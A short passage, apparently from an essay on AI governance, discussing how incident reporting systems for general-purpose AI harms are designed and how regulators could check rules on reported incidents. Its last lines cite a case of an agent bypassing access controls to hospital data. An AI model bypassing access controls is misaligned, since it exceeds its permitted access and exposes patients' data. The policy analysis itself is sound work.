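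Such lists are still useful for finding hazards a designer has overlooked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes seven choices in setting up a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether near misses count. The number of runs is not one of the seven, but a regulator who wants to check a budget would have to require reports to include it. A regulator can check a ban without that number. If an agent must never bypass access controls, the hospital data case is enough to prove a violation.
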